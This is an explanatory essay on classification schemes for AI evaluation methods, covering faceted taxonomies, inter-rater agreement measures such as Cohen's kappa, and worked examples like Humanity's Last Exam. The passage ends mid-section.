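# Taxonomies for classifying AI evaluation methods and benchmarks

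## Evaluation instruments, facets and agreement between raters

A taxonomy of AI evaluation methods is an organised scheme for describing tests of AI systems, rather than the systems themselves. A rater using one might record whether a test runs in a simulation or on a real street, or whether a person or a program marks the answers. The need for such schemes grew with the number of tests, which Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) put in the thousands, across almost every area of AI, in *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*. They found only scattered terms for describing tests, such as "realism" and "coverage", which researchers usually applied to one test at a time. They took part of their vocabulary from psychological testing, which described tests more systematically.

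### Benchmarks, competitions and red-teaming

Cohn and colleagues use "evaluation instrument" to cover benchmarks, competitions, tests, evaluation standards, and datasets used to assess a system. A shared term helps because the everyday names describe how people organise a test more than what the test is like.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a chatbot can handle its customers' questions. A benchmark would be a fixed set of, say, 1,000 questions with accepted answers and a scoring rule, and anyone could run any chatbot on it at any time and compare percentages. A competition could use the same questions, but the organisers would keep them secret, set a date and rank the teams that entered, so a team's place would depend partly on the other entrants. In a red-teaming exercise, which has no answer key, the bank would hire a dozen people to spend a week trying to make the chatbot reveal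 another customer's balance, and they would produce a list of the attacks that worked. An empty list could mean that the chatbot is safe or that the attackers didn't think of an attack that would have worked.

That ambiguity makes red-teaming a borderline case, and Cohn and colleagues do not list it. One can reasonably treat a red-teaming exercise as an instrument once someone has written down the targets, the time allowed and the success criteria, because another team could then repeat it.

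The names for types of instrument also overlap. Among the 23 instruments that Cohn and colleagues examined, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common-sense reasoning, appears as a test, a benchmark and a competition. Readers therefore learn rather little about an instrument from its type.

### Trees, facets and quality scales

Researchers use the word "taxonomy" for classification schemes that work quite differently. The most familiar is a tree of exclusive categories, in which each instrument has exactly one place. A medical question-answering benchmark, for example, would go in "medical question answering", which is part of "question answering", which is part of "language". A tree makes instruments easy to find, but it works badly for those that span several categories. RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, involves computer vision, navigation and cooperation with people.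 Whoever builds the tree must either file the competition under one of these and hide the others, or file it under several and give up exclusivity.

A faceted scheme avoids the choice. A facet is one feature on which instruments differ, with a fixed list of possible values, and a rater gives each instrument a value on every facet. Five facets with three values each distinguish 243 kinds of instrument (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) but need only fifteen definitions, whereas a tree would need 243 end points. Cohn and colleagues use a scheme of this type with eighteen facets. For the scheme to work, the value on one facet must not determine the value on another. Some correlation is acceptable, but raters who disagree on one of two correlated facets are then likely to disagree on the other. For example, Cohn and colleagues observed that raters who see an instrument as measuring performance on a task, rather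 than some broader capability, also tend to judge its results free of contamination by other skills.

A quality scale ranks instruments from worse to better, which requires a judgement beyond describing them. For example, driving tests in a simulator and on public roads differ in realism, but which is better depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone studying how a car brakes on ice under repeatable conditions may well prefer the simulator.

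In practice, describing an instrument and grading it overlap. Cohn and colleagues printed the preferred or most challenging values of many facets in blue, and left a facet uncoloured where they thought no value was better than another. They also conceded that one of the blue values, the automatic generation of new test items, is not always an improvement, since a learning system may work out how the generator operates. A reader who adds up an instrument's blue values is grading the instrument, and that grade needs its own justification.

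### What makes a facet usable

A rater, who may be a person or a language model, follows a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for choosing a value or score. Raters have the most difficulty with cases on the boundary between values. The realism facet of Cohn and colleagues has four values, "toy", "gamified", "realistic" and "real-life", and the last two proved hard to tell apart. Their rubric includes a note that "real-life" does not require a finished product, so a prototype chatbot on a real social network would qualify. Notes like this, written about actual borderline cases, probably help a rater more than a longer general definition.

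The values must also be exhaustive, so that every instrument fits one of them. Designers usually ensure this by adding a residual option. Cohn and colleagues let raters answer "other" on the purpose of an instrument and specify what they mean, and they allow "N/A" on reliability when the testing method is unclear. But "N/A" can mean either that the question makes no sense for the instrument or that nobody could find the answer. A rubric that merges these two meanings makes poor documentation look like a property of the test.

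A facet is of little use if raters cannot find the information needed to apply it. Cohn and colleagues traced part of the disagreement among their raters to instruments whose organisers had published too little to show what they measured. Popular instruments had the opposite problem, because many papers used the same test but described it differently, some in terms of task performance and others in terms of capability. A rubric can reduce this problem by specifying which document and version raters should use.

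It cannot remove the need for interpretation. In their example, object recognition is arguably either a visual capability or a specific task, and further reading will not settle which.

Some instruments need more than one value on the same facet. A robotics contest may hold its qualifying round in a simulator and its final in a real kitchen, and an examination may have a multiple-choice part that a program marks and an essay part that teachers mark. Designers can add a "mixed" value, as Cohn and colleagues did for scoring, which is compact but does not record the proportions. They can split the instrument and rate its parts separately, which keeps the detail but changes the number of instruments in the sample. Or they can let raters tick several values, which complicates the statistics because the common measures of agreement assume one value per item.

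### Validity, reliability and fairness

The usual reference for these terms is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with other professional bodies. The *Standards* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Calling a test "valid" is therefore incomplete without stating the interpretation and use. For example, a chatbot's score on the bank's 1,000 questions might support the conclusion that it answers routine enquiries correctly but give no support for letting it move money.

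A construct is the underlying ability or property that a test is meant to measure. An interpretation of the test's scores can be invalid because the test leaves out part of the construct, or because the scores also depend on something outside it, as when reading speed affects scores on a mathematics test.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the extent to which scores stay the same over replications of a measurement procedure. They distinguish it from a reliability coefficient, which is just one way to quantify it. They also say that no definition of a replication is universally correct. The investigator decides what may vary between replications (the questions, the day, the person marking), and the coefficient reflects only the sources of error that varied. A coefficient computed from a single sitting ignores day-to-day variation and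 so tends to overstate reliability.

Taxonomies of evaluations involve two kinds of reliability that are easy to confuse. An instrument is reliable if the same AI system gets much the same score when someone tests it again. A rubric has inter-rater reliability if raters working independently give the same instrument the same values. Raters could all describe a benchmark identically even if its scores vary widely when the same system is retested.

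Lee and Harris note that systematic error can reduce validity without affecting reliability. For example, two raters who misread the rubric in the same way can agree perfectly on the wrong values.

Fairness has equal standing with validity and reliability in the *Standards*. According to AERA's briefing on the *Standards*, the fairness chapter covers access for everyone in the intended population, the removal of irrelevant influences on performance, and appropriate reporting of results. Cohn and colleagues adapt the idea somewhat for AI systems, asking whether an instrument treats all test takers equally, which includes whether it favours a particular technology. They group their facets under validity, reliability and fairness, which correspond roughly to what an instrument measures, how it measures it and whom it tests.

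### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same value. It overstates reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters choosing at random between two equally likely values would agree about half the time, while with four such values they would agree only a quarter of the time. The same percentage can therefore indicate different levels of reliability on facets with different numbers of values.

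Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is an attempt to subtract the luck. Its formula is

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement to expect by chance. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, set out the calculation of *Pe* for two values. Take the proportion of items to which the first rater gave "yes" and multiply it by the second rater's proportion of "yes"; do the same for "no"; add the two products. The top line of the formula is then the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

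Cohen's kappa fits two fixed raters who both judge every item. Other designs call for other coefficients:

- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, who may change from item to item as long as each item receives the same number of ratings.
- Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and on ordered scales it counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.
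- The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores and, depending on the version, requires raters to give the same numbers or only to score consistently relative to one another.

For instruments that need several values per item, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) generalises Fleiss' kappa to items that belong to one or more categories, including categories arranged in a hierarchy.

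Researchers often describe agreement results with labels such as "fair" or "substantial", but Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for these labels somewhat arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that kappa values from different studies can be compared only roughly, because the coefficient depends heavily on how the data are distributed.

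Many authors skip chance correction. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known failings, and a few had no ratings to report on, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

The survey also suggests that raters agree more on facets stated in the text than on those they must interpret. Caban and three language models independently coded all 55 papers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.834 for which coefficient a paper reported, which can be read from the text. It was between 0.371 and 0.536 for questions that required interpretation, such as whether the coefficient suited the design. According to Caban, Krippendorff recommends an alpha of 0.8 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

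### How 90% agreement can give a low kappa

Chance correction has an awkward consequence when one value is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, classify 100 instruments by purpose as either "research", for instruments meant to stimulate new work, or "certification", for those that check whether a system meets a standard.

| | Ben: research | Ben: certification | Total |
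|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: research** | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| **Ana: certification** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 89 + 1 = 90 instruments, so *Po* is 0.90. Each answered "research" 94% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of cases and both choose "certification" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. *Pe* is the sum, 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0128 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.11.

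Ana and Ben agreed on only slightly more of the 100 instruments than two people would by chance. If two people each assigned 94 "research" and 6 "certification" labels at random, they would agree on about 89 instruments on average.

For a given number of disagreements, kappa depends heavily on how many items both raters gave the rare value. Had Ana and Ben agreed on 45 instruments of each kind, with the same ten disagreements, *Pe* would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two more tables with 90% agreement and ten evenly split disagreements. Kappa is 0.44 in the table where both raters chose the rare value for five items, and −0.05 in the table where they never both chose it.

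The effect also occurs in real data. In data used by Kowalska and colleagues, two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs for breeding and agreed on 53 of them (88%). Almost all the dogs passed, and kappa was 0.18. Kappa rose to 0.77 when the researchers kept the seven disagreements but redistributed the agreements so that passes and failures were about equally common. In their simulations, kappa was most stable when the more common value made up no more than about three quarters of the items. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the start of the problem lower, at around 60%.

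Statisticians disagree about what to do about this low figure. Some consider it a defect and prefer a coefficient that is less sensitive to how common each value is. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic. Kilem Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and would give Ana and Ben 0.89. An adjusted kappa, equal to twice the observed agreement minus one, would give them 0.80, the same as their ordinary kappa if both values had been equally common.

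But the values were not equally common, so Kowalska and colleagues treat such figures as aids to reading kappa, not replacements for it. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for each value. This is twice the number of items on which both raters chose the value, divided by the number of times each rater chose it, added together. For Ana and Ben, agreement is 178/188, or 95%, on "research" and 2/12, or 17%, on "certification". These two figures are more useful than any single coefficient because they show that agreement is low only on "certification".

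### When most instruments look alike

AI evaluation routinely produces tables like Ana and Ben's. Cohn and colleagues examined 23 instruments, nearly all of which exist to foster research, and they point out that there cannot be much disagreement with so little variation. If a facet has two values and two raters each independently choose the first with probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when the values are equally common and only 11% when one of them is chosen 94% of the time. High agreement on a facet with so little variation is therefore weak evidence that the rubric defines it well, because the raters have rarely had to use the definition.

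Kappa is undefined when both raters give the same single value to every instrument, because *Po* and *Pe* are then both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened to two pairs of reviewers in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management* (2026), a review of studies from Nigeria, when both members of each pair rejected every article in their batch. Each pair agreed completely, but nobody could tell from those batches whether its members would also have agreed on which articles to keep.

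Averaging agreement over a whole rubric can hide low agreement on the facets that distinguish the instruments. If eight of ten facets barely vary between instruments and show 95% agreement, while the other two vary a good deal and show 60%, the mean is 88%, which looks respectable.

Rare values also matter because one reason to classify instruments is to find methodological gaps, the kinds of evaluation that hardly anyone carries out. Ana and Ben each found six certification instruments, which makes the count look reliable, but they agreed on only one of the eleven that at least one of them had named. Certification is rare despite this disagreement, since even eleven instruments in a hundred is few, but a list of the certification instruments, or any statement about what they have in common, would be unreliable.

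Cohn and colleagues looked for instruments likely to differ on their facets. A more varied sample tests a rubric better because it gives raters enough unusual cases to disagree about. But it is poor evidence of how rare those cases are, because the researchers went looking for them.

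## Conceptual frameworks and the eighteen facets of 2022

Researchers have mostly used argument to decide which features of an instrument to record before rating it. They start from a view of what testing is for, work out what a test would need to serve that purpose, and turn each requirement into a property or facet. This method can include features that no existing test has, which a scheme built by sorting existing benchmarks would probably miss. But argument alone cannot establish that two people would apply a facet in the same way, and the list tends to reflect the designers' own aims.

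### Twelve properties of an intelligence test

An early list comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, who compared eleven proposed tests. They complained that few researchers knew of any alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. They rated each proposal on twelve properties:

- **Valid:** it captures intelligence and not some related quantity.
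- **Informative:** the result is a number or a set of numbers, not just a pass or fail.
- **Wide range:** it covers everything from very low to superhuman intelligence.
- **General:** one could apply it to a fly or to a learning algorithm.
- **Dynamic:** it takes account of learning over time.
- **Unbiased:** it favours no culture or species.
- **Fundamental:** it does not need revision as technology changes.
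- **Formal:** its definition is precise and ideally mathematical.
- **Objective:** it does not depend on the opinions of human judges.
- **Fully defined:** no part remains unspecified.
- **Universal:** it does not take humans as the reference point.
- **Practical:** one can run it quickly and automatically.

Several of these properties address flaws in particular tests. Turing test results depend on the judges, and in one contest a person failed because a judge thought no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Human IQ tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a set of specialised routines for IQ questions, which is safe for people but not for programs.

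All twelve properties are virtues, so this is a quality scale and not a neutral description. Legg and Hutter gave each test a "yes", "debatable", "no" or "unknown" on each property, and conceded that some of their scores were themselves debatable. They also had an entry of their own in the comparison, a measure they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent under test and μ is an environment in which it can act and earn rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The measure is formal and universal almost by construction. However, no program can compute *K*, so nobody can run the test without a substitute for it, and Legg and Hutter call finding one the key challenge.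 Their list includes "practical", which counts against their own measure, but it also gives weight to mathematical form, as one would expect from the measure's inventors.

The properties also overlap. A test that favours humans is both biased towards a species and anthropocentric, so it scores lower on both "unbiased" and "universal". Adding up the scores would therefore count the same fault twice.

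Some of these ideas recur in later work. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a longer paper by the same two authors, adds that the result should be an absolute measure, which makes it easy to compare many agents. *I-athlon*, a 2016 proposal for a multi-event test, has a shorter list that includes automation, objective scoring, and the ability to register gradual progress.

### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, began with two old definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines, and Marvin Minsky defined it as the making of machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if people did them. Under Minsky's definition, an evaluator only needs to check whether the machine does the task, but under McCarthy's the evaluator has to assess the machine's intelligence, which is harder. Hernández-Orallo concluded that specialised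 systems call for task-oriented evaluation and general systems for ability-oriented evaluation, and developed the argument in a 2016 journal article.

In task-oriented evaluation, the usual score is a weighted average:

Φ = Σ *p*(μ) · E[*R*(π, μ)]

*R* is the result of system π on problem μ, E is its expected value, and *p* is the weight of each problem. The weights can greatly affect the overall score. For example, a translation program that gets 90% on news and 50% on contracts scores 82% overall if news makes up four fifths of the test, but 58% if contracts do.

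Hernández-Orallo defines an ability as a property of a system that allows it to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Tasks are measuring instruments and abilities are constructs, so an evaluator has to infer an ability from results on tasks. This inference can be wrong, because a program with little or no general ability can score very well by recognising which of several known problems it has been given and running a solution that its programmers wrote for that problem. Hernández-Orallo calls this trick the "big switch".

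Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the same distinction with mazes, using "capability" for what Hernández-Orallo calls an ability. One evaluator might report that a system solved 80% of the mazes in a test, and another the largest maze that it solves reliably. Adding easy mazes to the test changes the percentage but should not change the size limit. The size limit is more useful for predicting how the system will do on new mazes, but finding it requires knowing how size affects performance, and most capabilities have no measure of difficulty as convenient as maze size.

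Some historical evidence supports preferring abilities to tasks. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s but needed another twenty years to match people at Go. Success at one board game was a poor guide to success at another. *Just aware enough* (2026) applies the distinction between abilities and tasks to the evaluation of awareness in artificial systems, and warns that task results alone may reveal only isolated successes.

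Hernández-Orallo's 2014 survey also contains early versions of several later facets. It distinguishes evaluation by human judges, on sets of problems, and through matches between systems, where a result depends on the opponents. It recommends generating new problems, because developers can tailor a system to a small public collection. It notes that none of the AI benchmarks it covers was adaptive. Hernández-Orallo later co-wrote the 2022 framework, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

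### The case against a single battery

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, organised the subject around why one evaluates, what one measures and how. They start with the evaluators, who need different information about the same system. A developer looks for weaknesses to repair, a user wants to know whether the system will do a job, a teacher wants to follow its progress, and a rival looks for something to exploit.

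Under "what", they list performance, adaptivity, robustness and understanding. Their main complaint is that most tests measure a system only once, although a general system has to keep learning. To measure whether learning carries over, for example, an evaluator could train a system on task X and then task Y, and compare its result on Y with that of a copy trained only on Y. The system trained on both may do worse, because what it learned on X can contradict what it needs to know for Y.

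Bieger and colleagues conclude that looking for a single test, or even a single standard battery, is futile. They call for a "task theory", an account of how a task's features determine what it can reveal, which would let evaluators design tests for particular needs. They acknowledge that they have no such theory, so their framework classifies questions about systems and has no fields for a rater to fill in. Its lasting point is that one cannot judge a test without knowing who will use the result.

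### From the *Standards* to eighteen facets

Cohn and colleagues developed their facets for AI and the Future of Skills, a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on what AI can do compared with people. They discussed drafts at project meetings in 2021. They wanted a set of features that would apply to any instrument. AI research had no systematic set, so they turned to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The choice makes sense because examiners have long had to infer something unobservable from a limited set of answers, as ability-oriented evaluation requires.

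The 2022 framework takes its division into validity, reliability and fairness from the *Standards*, but renames reliability "consistency". Validity concerns whether an instrument measures what one wants to measure, consistency whether it does so effectively and verifiably, and fairness whether it treats all test takers equally. Each group has six facets. The two coordinators of the work drew up the list partly by using the first two instruments in their sample, the Winograd Schema Challenge and a collection of Atari video games.

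| Group | Facet | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Purpose | Why the instrument exists | research; conformity (certifying that a system meets a standard); other |
| | Capability | Whether it measures only results on a task or also a broader capability | task performance; capability |
| | Reference | Whether results stand alone or are relative to something such as human performance | absolute; relative |
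| | Coverage | Whether the items fairly represent what the test should measure | biased; representative |
| | Specificity | Whether other skills affect the results | specific; contaminated |
| | Realism | How close the test is to real conditions | toy; gamified; realistic; real-life |
| Consistency | Judgeability | Who or what does the scoring | manual; automated; mixed |
| | Containedness | Whether outside factors can affect a test in progress | fully contained; partial interference; not contained |
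| | Reproducibility | Whether one can give exactly the same test again | non-reproducible; stochastic; exact |
| | Reliability | Whether the same system would get a similar score again | reliable; non-reliable; N/A |
| | Variation | Where the items come from | fixed; altered (for example, with added noise); procedural (newly generated) |
| | Adjustability | Whether features such as difficulty are known and used | unstructured; ablatable; adaptive |
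| Fairness | Antecedents | Whether the test was new or came from a human test | created; retrofitted |
| | Ambition | Whether the makers had near or distant goals | short; long |
| | Partiality | Whether it favours some technologies, conditions or cultures | partial; impartial |
| | Objectivity | How firmly the specification is set in advance | loose; customised; fully independent |
| | Progression | Whether the score captures one moment or development during the test | static; developmental |
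| | Autonomy | Whether the system works alone, with others or as a part | autonomous; coupled; component |

The eighteen facets have 47 values in total, which allow about 20 million combinations. Raters have to be careful with some of the terms. For example, "contaminated" means that skills other than the intended one affect the score, not that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, as it more commonly does in AI.

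Adjustability is probably the least familiar facet. An "ablatable" instrument labels its items by features such as difficulty, so that one can break the results down afterwards. An adaptive one uses those features to choose what to ask. The reason for doing so comes from item response theory, a statistical model that Hernández-Orallo's survey borrows from human testing. In this model, the probability of a correct answer is

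*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test taker's proficiency, *b* the item's difficulty, *a* how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers, and *c* the chance of guessing correctly. Take a question with four options, so that *c* is 0.25, and let *a* be 1.5. A system whose proficiency equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. Systems four and five units above it both succeed more than 99% of the time, so the question can hardly separate them. An adaptive test avoids wasting questions in this way.

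### An illustration: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, is a useful case because it is hard to classify despite its simple design. It has 2,500 public questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other academic subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time had failed to answer. Some are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer, which a language model compares with the official one. The organisers also keep a private set of questions.

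The values below are an illustration and not the product of a rating exercise.

| Facet | Illustrative value | Where a second careful rater could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | research | Little room |
| Capability | capability | Task performance, if the rater goes by what the score can show |
| Reference | absolute | Little room |
| Coverage | biased | Representative, if the target is only questions that models find hard |
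| Specificity | contaminated | Specific, if the rater chose task performance above |
| Realism | realistic | Toy, since few jobs consist of isolated exam questions |
| Judgeability | automated | Little room |
| Containedness | fully contained | Not contained, if the model may search the web |
| Reproducibility | exact | Stochastic, if random variation in the grading model counts |
| Reliability | reliable | Little room |
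| Variation | fixed | Little room |
| Adjustability | ablatable | Unstructured or adaptive |
| Antecedents | created | Little room |
| Ambition | long | Short, if the aim was mainly to replace benchmarks that had become too easy |
| Partiality | impartial | Partial, because the filter used the failures of particular models |
| Objectivity | fully independent | Little room |
| Progression | static | Little room |
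| Autonomy | autonomous | Coupled, if the model works with outside tools |

Ten of the eighteen values are open to reasonable dispute. Two of those disputes, on containedness and autonomy, would disappear if the rubric specified whether to rate the exam with or without web search, but the others are harder to settle.

Capability is the most important of them. The makers wanted to measure expert-level knowledge and reasoning, which sounds like a capability. But the headline result is the percentage of correct answers, which would rise if someone added easier questions, so the exam is performance-oriented by Burden's criterion. The rating also depends on how the facet is worded. In 2022, Cohn and colleagues ask whether the makers designed the instrument to also measure a capability. In a later OECD chapter, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo ask whether it can measure one, so a rater could consistently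 answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

A rater could make a case for any of the three values of adjustability. The questions have subject labels, so results in chemistry and history can be compared, which suggests "ablatable". A rater who thinks difficulty is what matters may prefer "unstructured", since the exam does not grade its questions by difficulty. The definition of "adaptive" includes choosing items adversarially, and the organisers did roughly that when they discarded every question the models could answer. But they did so only once, while building the exam, and every system now gets the same questions. A note in the rubric could settle which value applies.

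Reliability, by contrast, is a fairly minor concern. If a model's answers to different questions vary independently from run to run, the standard deviation of its score over 2,500 questions is at most one percentage point.

The exercise also shows that no facet covers whether the official answers are correct, although an error there would lower the score of a system that answered correctly. Nor does any facet record whether a model saw the questions during training. The value "fixed" suggests this risk, since a model may have seen published questions, but a rater has nowhere to note that the private set is meant to guard against it.

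### Are the facets independent?

Hernández-Orallo's chapter on AI capabilities lists fourteen cognitive abilities. The main criterion for separating two abilities was that a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. One can apply the same test to two facets by checking whether every combination of their values is possible.

Capability and specificity fail this test. The rubric suggests that an instrument measuring task performance should count as specific, which rules out one of the four combinations and removes about five million of the 20 million. The reason is that if the construct is only success on the task, every skill that contributes to success is part of it. But for Humanity's Last Exam, a single disagreement about capability would probably appear in the results as two.

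Cohn and colleagues describe variation, adjustability and coverage as closely related, and Burden's notation helps to show why. Burden describes each item as the output of a function, μ = *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where the *x*s are features such as the height and width of a maze, and the evaluator draws items from some distribution. Variation concerns how the items are produced, adjustability concerns whether the evaluator knows and uses the *x*s, and coverage concerns whether the distribution matches the one of interest. A team that writes a maze generator will settle all three at once, but they are separable in principle, because a fixed collection of mazes may have careful size labels or none, and may or may not contain a sensible range of sizes.

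The other pair Cohn and Hernández-Orallo mention is objectivity and reproducibility. They expect instruments with a fully independent specification to be exactly reproducible more often than others. Robot football is an exception, because its rules are fixed for every team but no match can be reproduced exactly.

Raters may struggle to distinguish coverage from partiality. Coverage is meant to concern the subject matter, and partiality the test takers. Cohn and colleagues illustrate partiality with a test of clinical decision systems whose training data include only Latin American patients but whose test data include patients from elsewhere. This mismatch could well favour some systems over others, but a rater might just as reasonably record it as a problem of coverage.

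### Does the fairness group concern fairness?

Only some of the facets concern equal treatment. Partiality and objectivity clearly do. Antecedents may do so indirectly, since a test made for people can disadvantage other kinds of test takers for irrelevant reasons. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores nothing on a written intelligence test because it cannot read.

The other three are harder to justify. Whether the makers had short-term or long-term goals does not affect how they treat competing systems. Progression concerns what the score describes, which is a matter of validity. Autonomy concerns where the system under test begins and ends. It fits well enough with Cohn and colleagues' statement that the fairness group deals roughly with who is measured, but that is a different question from whether everyone is treated equally.

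Some facets outside the fairness group also bear on fairness. The *Standards* distinguishes accommodations, which change a test but keep scores comparable, from modifications, which alter the construct being measured. For instance, an evaluator might leave out the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that include images so that a model without vision can take part. Whether its score is then comparable with those of other models is a typical fairness problem. Cohn and colleagues connect this distinction with four facets, but only objectivity is in the fairness group. Specificity is in the validity group, and variation and containedness are in the consistency group. Access, which the *Standards* treats as part of fairness, has no facet, although the price of a suitable robot can easily determine who enters a robotics contest.

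The headings are most useful for navigating a long list, and Cohn and colleagues claim little more for them. A "fairness score" averaged over the six facets would be almost meaningless.

### What a preferred value assumes

The blue values, which Cohn and colleagues call "preferred or most challenging", include absolute results and procedurally generated items. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo give the example of reliability, since a tester should choose a reliable instrument over an unreliable one, other things being equal. The capability facet has no preferred value because the choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. A company buying software to read invoices needs a result on that task, while a tester studying a broader capability needs an instrument that measures it.

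The "most challenging" test is not always the "preferred" one, because a test that every system fails cannot show which is closest to passing. In an earlier chapter for the OECD project, Cohn applied principles that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber had proposed for prize competitions, including reasonableness. The full Turing test did not meet that principle because it was far beyond the systems of the time.

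Even reliability, the least controversial preference, is preferable only when other things are equal, which they often aren't. Cohn and colleagues regard full containment as desirable and also call for more testing in real-life settings. But a delivery robot tested on a real street will meet rain and pedestrians, so making the test realistic means giving up some containment. No instrument can have every desirable feature, and the facets provide no basis for choosing which to give up.

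A more pointed objection to the preference for absolute results is that the OECD project exists largely to compare AI with human skills. A score relative to human performance may be more useful for that purpose, since a score of 70% means little to an education ministry that doesn't know what graduates would get. An engineer following one system from month to month would prefer the absolute score, which doesn't change when the comparison group does.

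Cohn and colleagues expected their facets to serve test makers, developers choosing a test and policy makers surveying the field, who have different uses for them. Yet the researchers sought variety in the blue values when choosing their sample, in order to include "different levels of quality", which treats the colours as a grade. It would be safer to tie each preference to a stated use. For example, "procedural" could be preferred for someone worried about memorised answers, and "fixed" for someone who needs to compare this year's systems with last year's on identical questions.

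## What realism, autonomy, coverage and containment mean in different schemes

Realism, autonomy, coverage and containment appear in most schemes for describing AI tests, but different schemes use the words for different features. Two raters using different schemes can therefore follow their rubrics correctly and still assign values that seem to conflict to the same test. Anyone who combines results from several schemes has to check the definitions first. Some definitions have also proved weak when raters or evaluators applied them to awkward cases.

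### Realism as resemblance, origin or messiness

The 2022 realism scale of Cohn and colleagues runs from "toy" through "gamified" and "realistic" to "real-life". A "realistic" test can take place in a simulator or a laboratory, while a "real-life" test takes place in the real world. The lower two values describe the task and the upper two describe the setting, so some tests fit more than one value. In one RoboCup league, for example, teams of humanoid robots play football. This test could be rated "gamified" because the task is a game, or "realistic" or even "real-life" because the robots, the ball and the collisions are physical. The scale is also coarse. About 80% of the ratings that Cohn and colleagues collected for their 23 instruments were "realistic", so that value does little to distinguish one instrument from another.

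*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) annotates more than 125 papers by "task origin", which records where the tasks came from rather than how lifelike they were. Task origin has three values. In "operation", the system works under real conditions, as when a self-driving car uses public roads. In "sample", the evaluator draws tasks from a distribution that represents real use, such as a selection of journeys. In "design", someone creates the tasks, for instance on a test circuit. Evaluators may design tasks because real ones would be dangerous or unethical, or because an artificial task can measure a property more accurately, so "design" does not rank below the other two in quality.

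A rater can usually find a task's origin in the documentation, which makes this facet easier to apply than resemblance. But tasks described as a "sample" may have been heavily selected. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, takes real problems from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, but includes only those that were well specified and that a program could check. Every task is real, but the collection does not represent ordinary programming, in which requests are often vague and nobody has written a test for the result.

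Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to list what such selection removes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated how long a task AI systems could complete, measured by the time that skilled people need for it. To check whether the results would carry over to real work, two contractors and a researcher rated the tasks on sixteen yes-or-no "messiness" factors. One factor is whether the task comes from real life or represents a complete real task. The other fifteen fall roughly into four groups:

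- **Costly mistakes:** the task involves a limited resource, is hard to reset, or allows errors that permanently lower the score.
- **A difficult environment:** conditions change by themselves, effects are hard to trace to causes, opponents exploit weaknesses, or several processes need coordination in real time.
- **Unclear success:** the scoring is partly hidden or not fully automatic, some requirements are implicit, or the system has no ready way to check its answer.
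- **Unusual demands:** the system has to look for information, handle a novel constraint, modify its own tools or improve its general performance.

Some of these definitions are very exact. For example, a task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner (at the 20th percentile of people with the right background) would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. The rater still has to guess that probability.

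Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the messiness factors matter, but the evidence is weakened because the researchers had picked factors they expected to make tasks harder and to trouble current models. They acknowledged that the factors might work less well for much older or newer models.

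The three approaches can diverge widely, as these illustrative ratings show.

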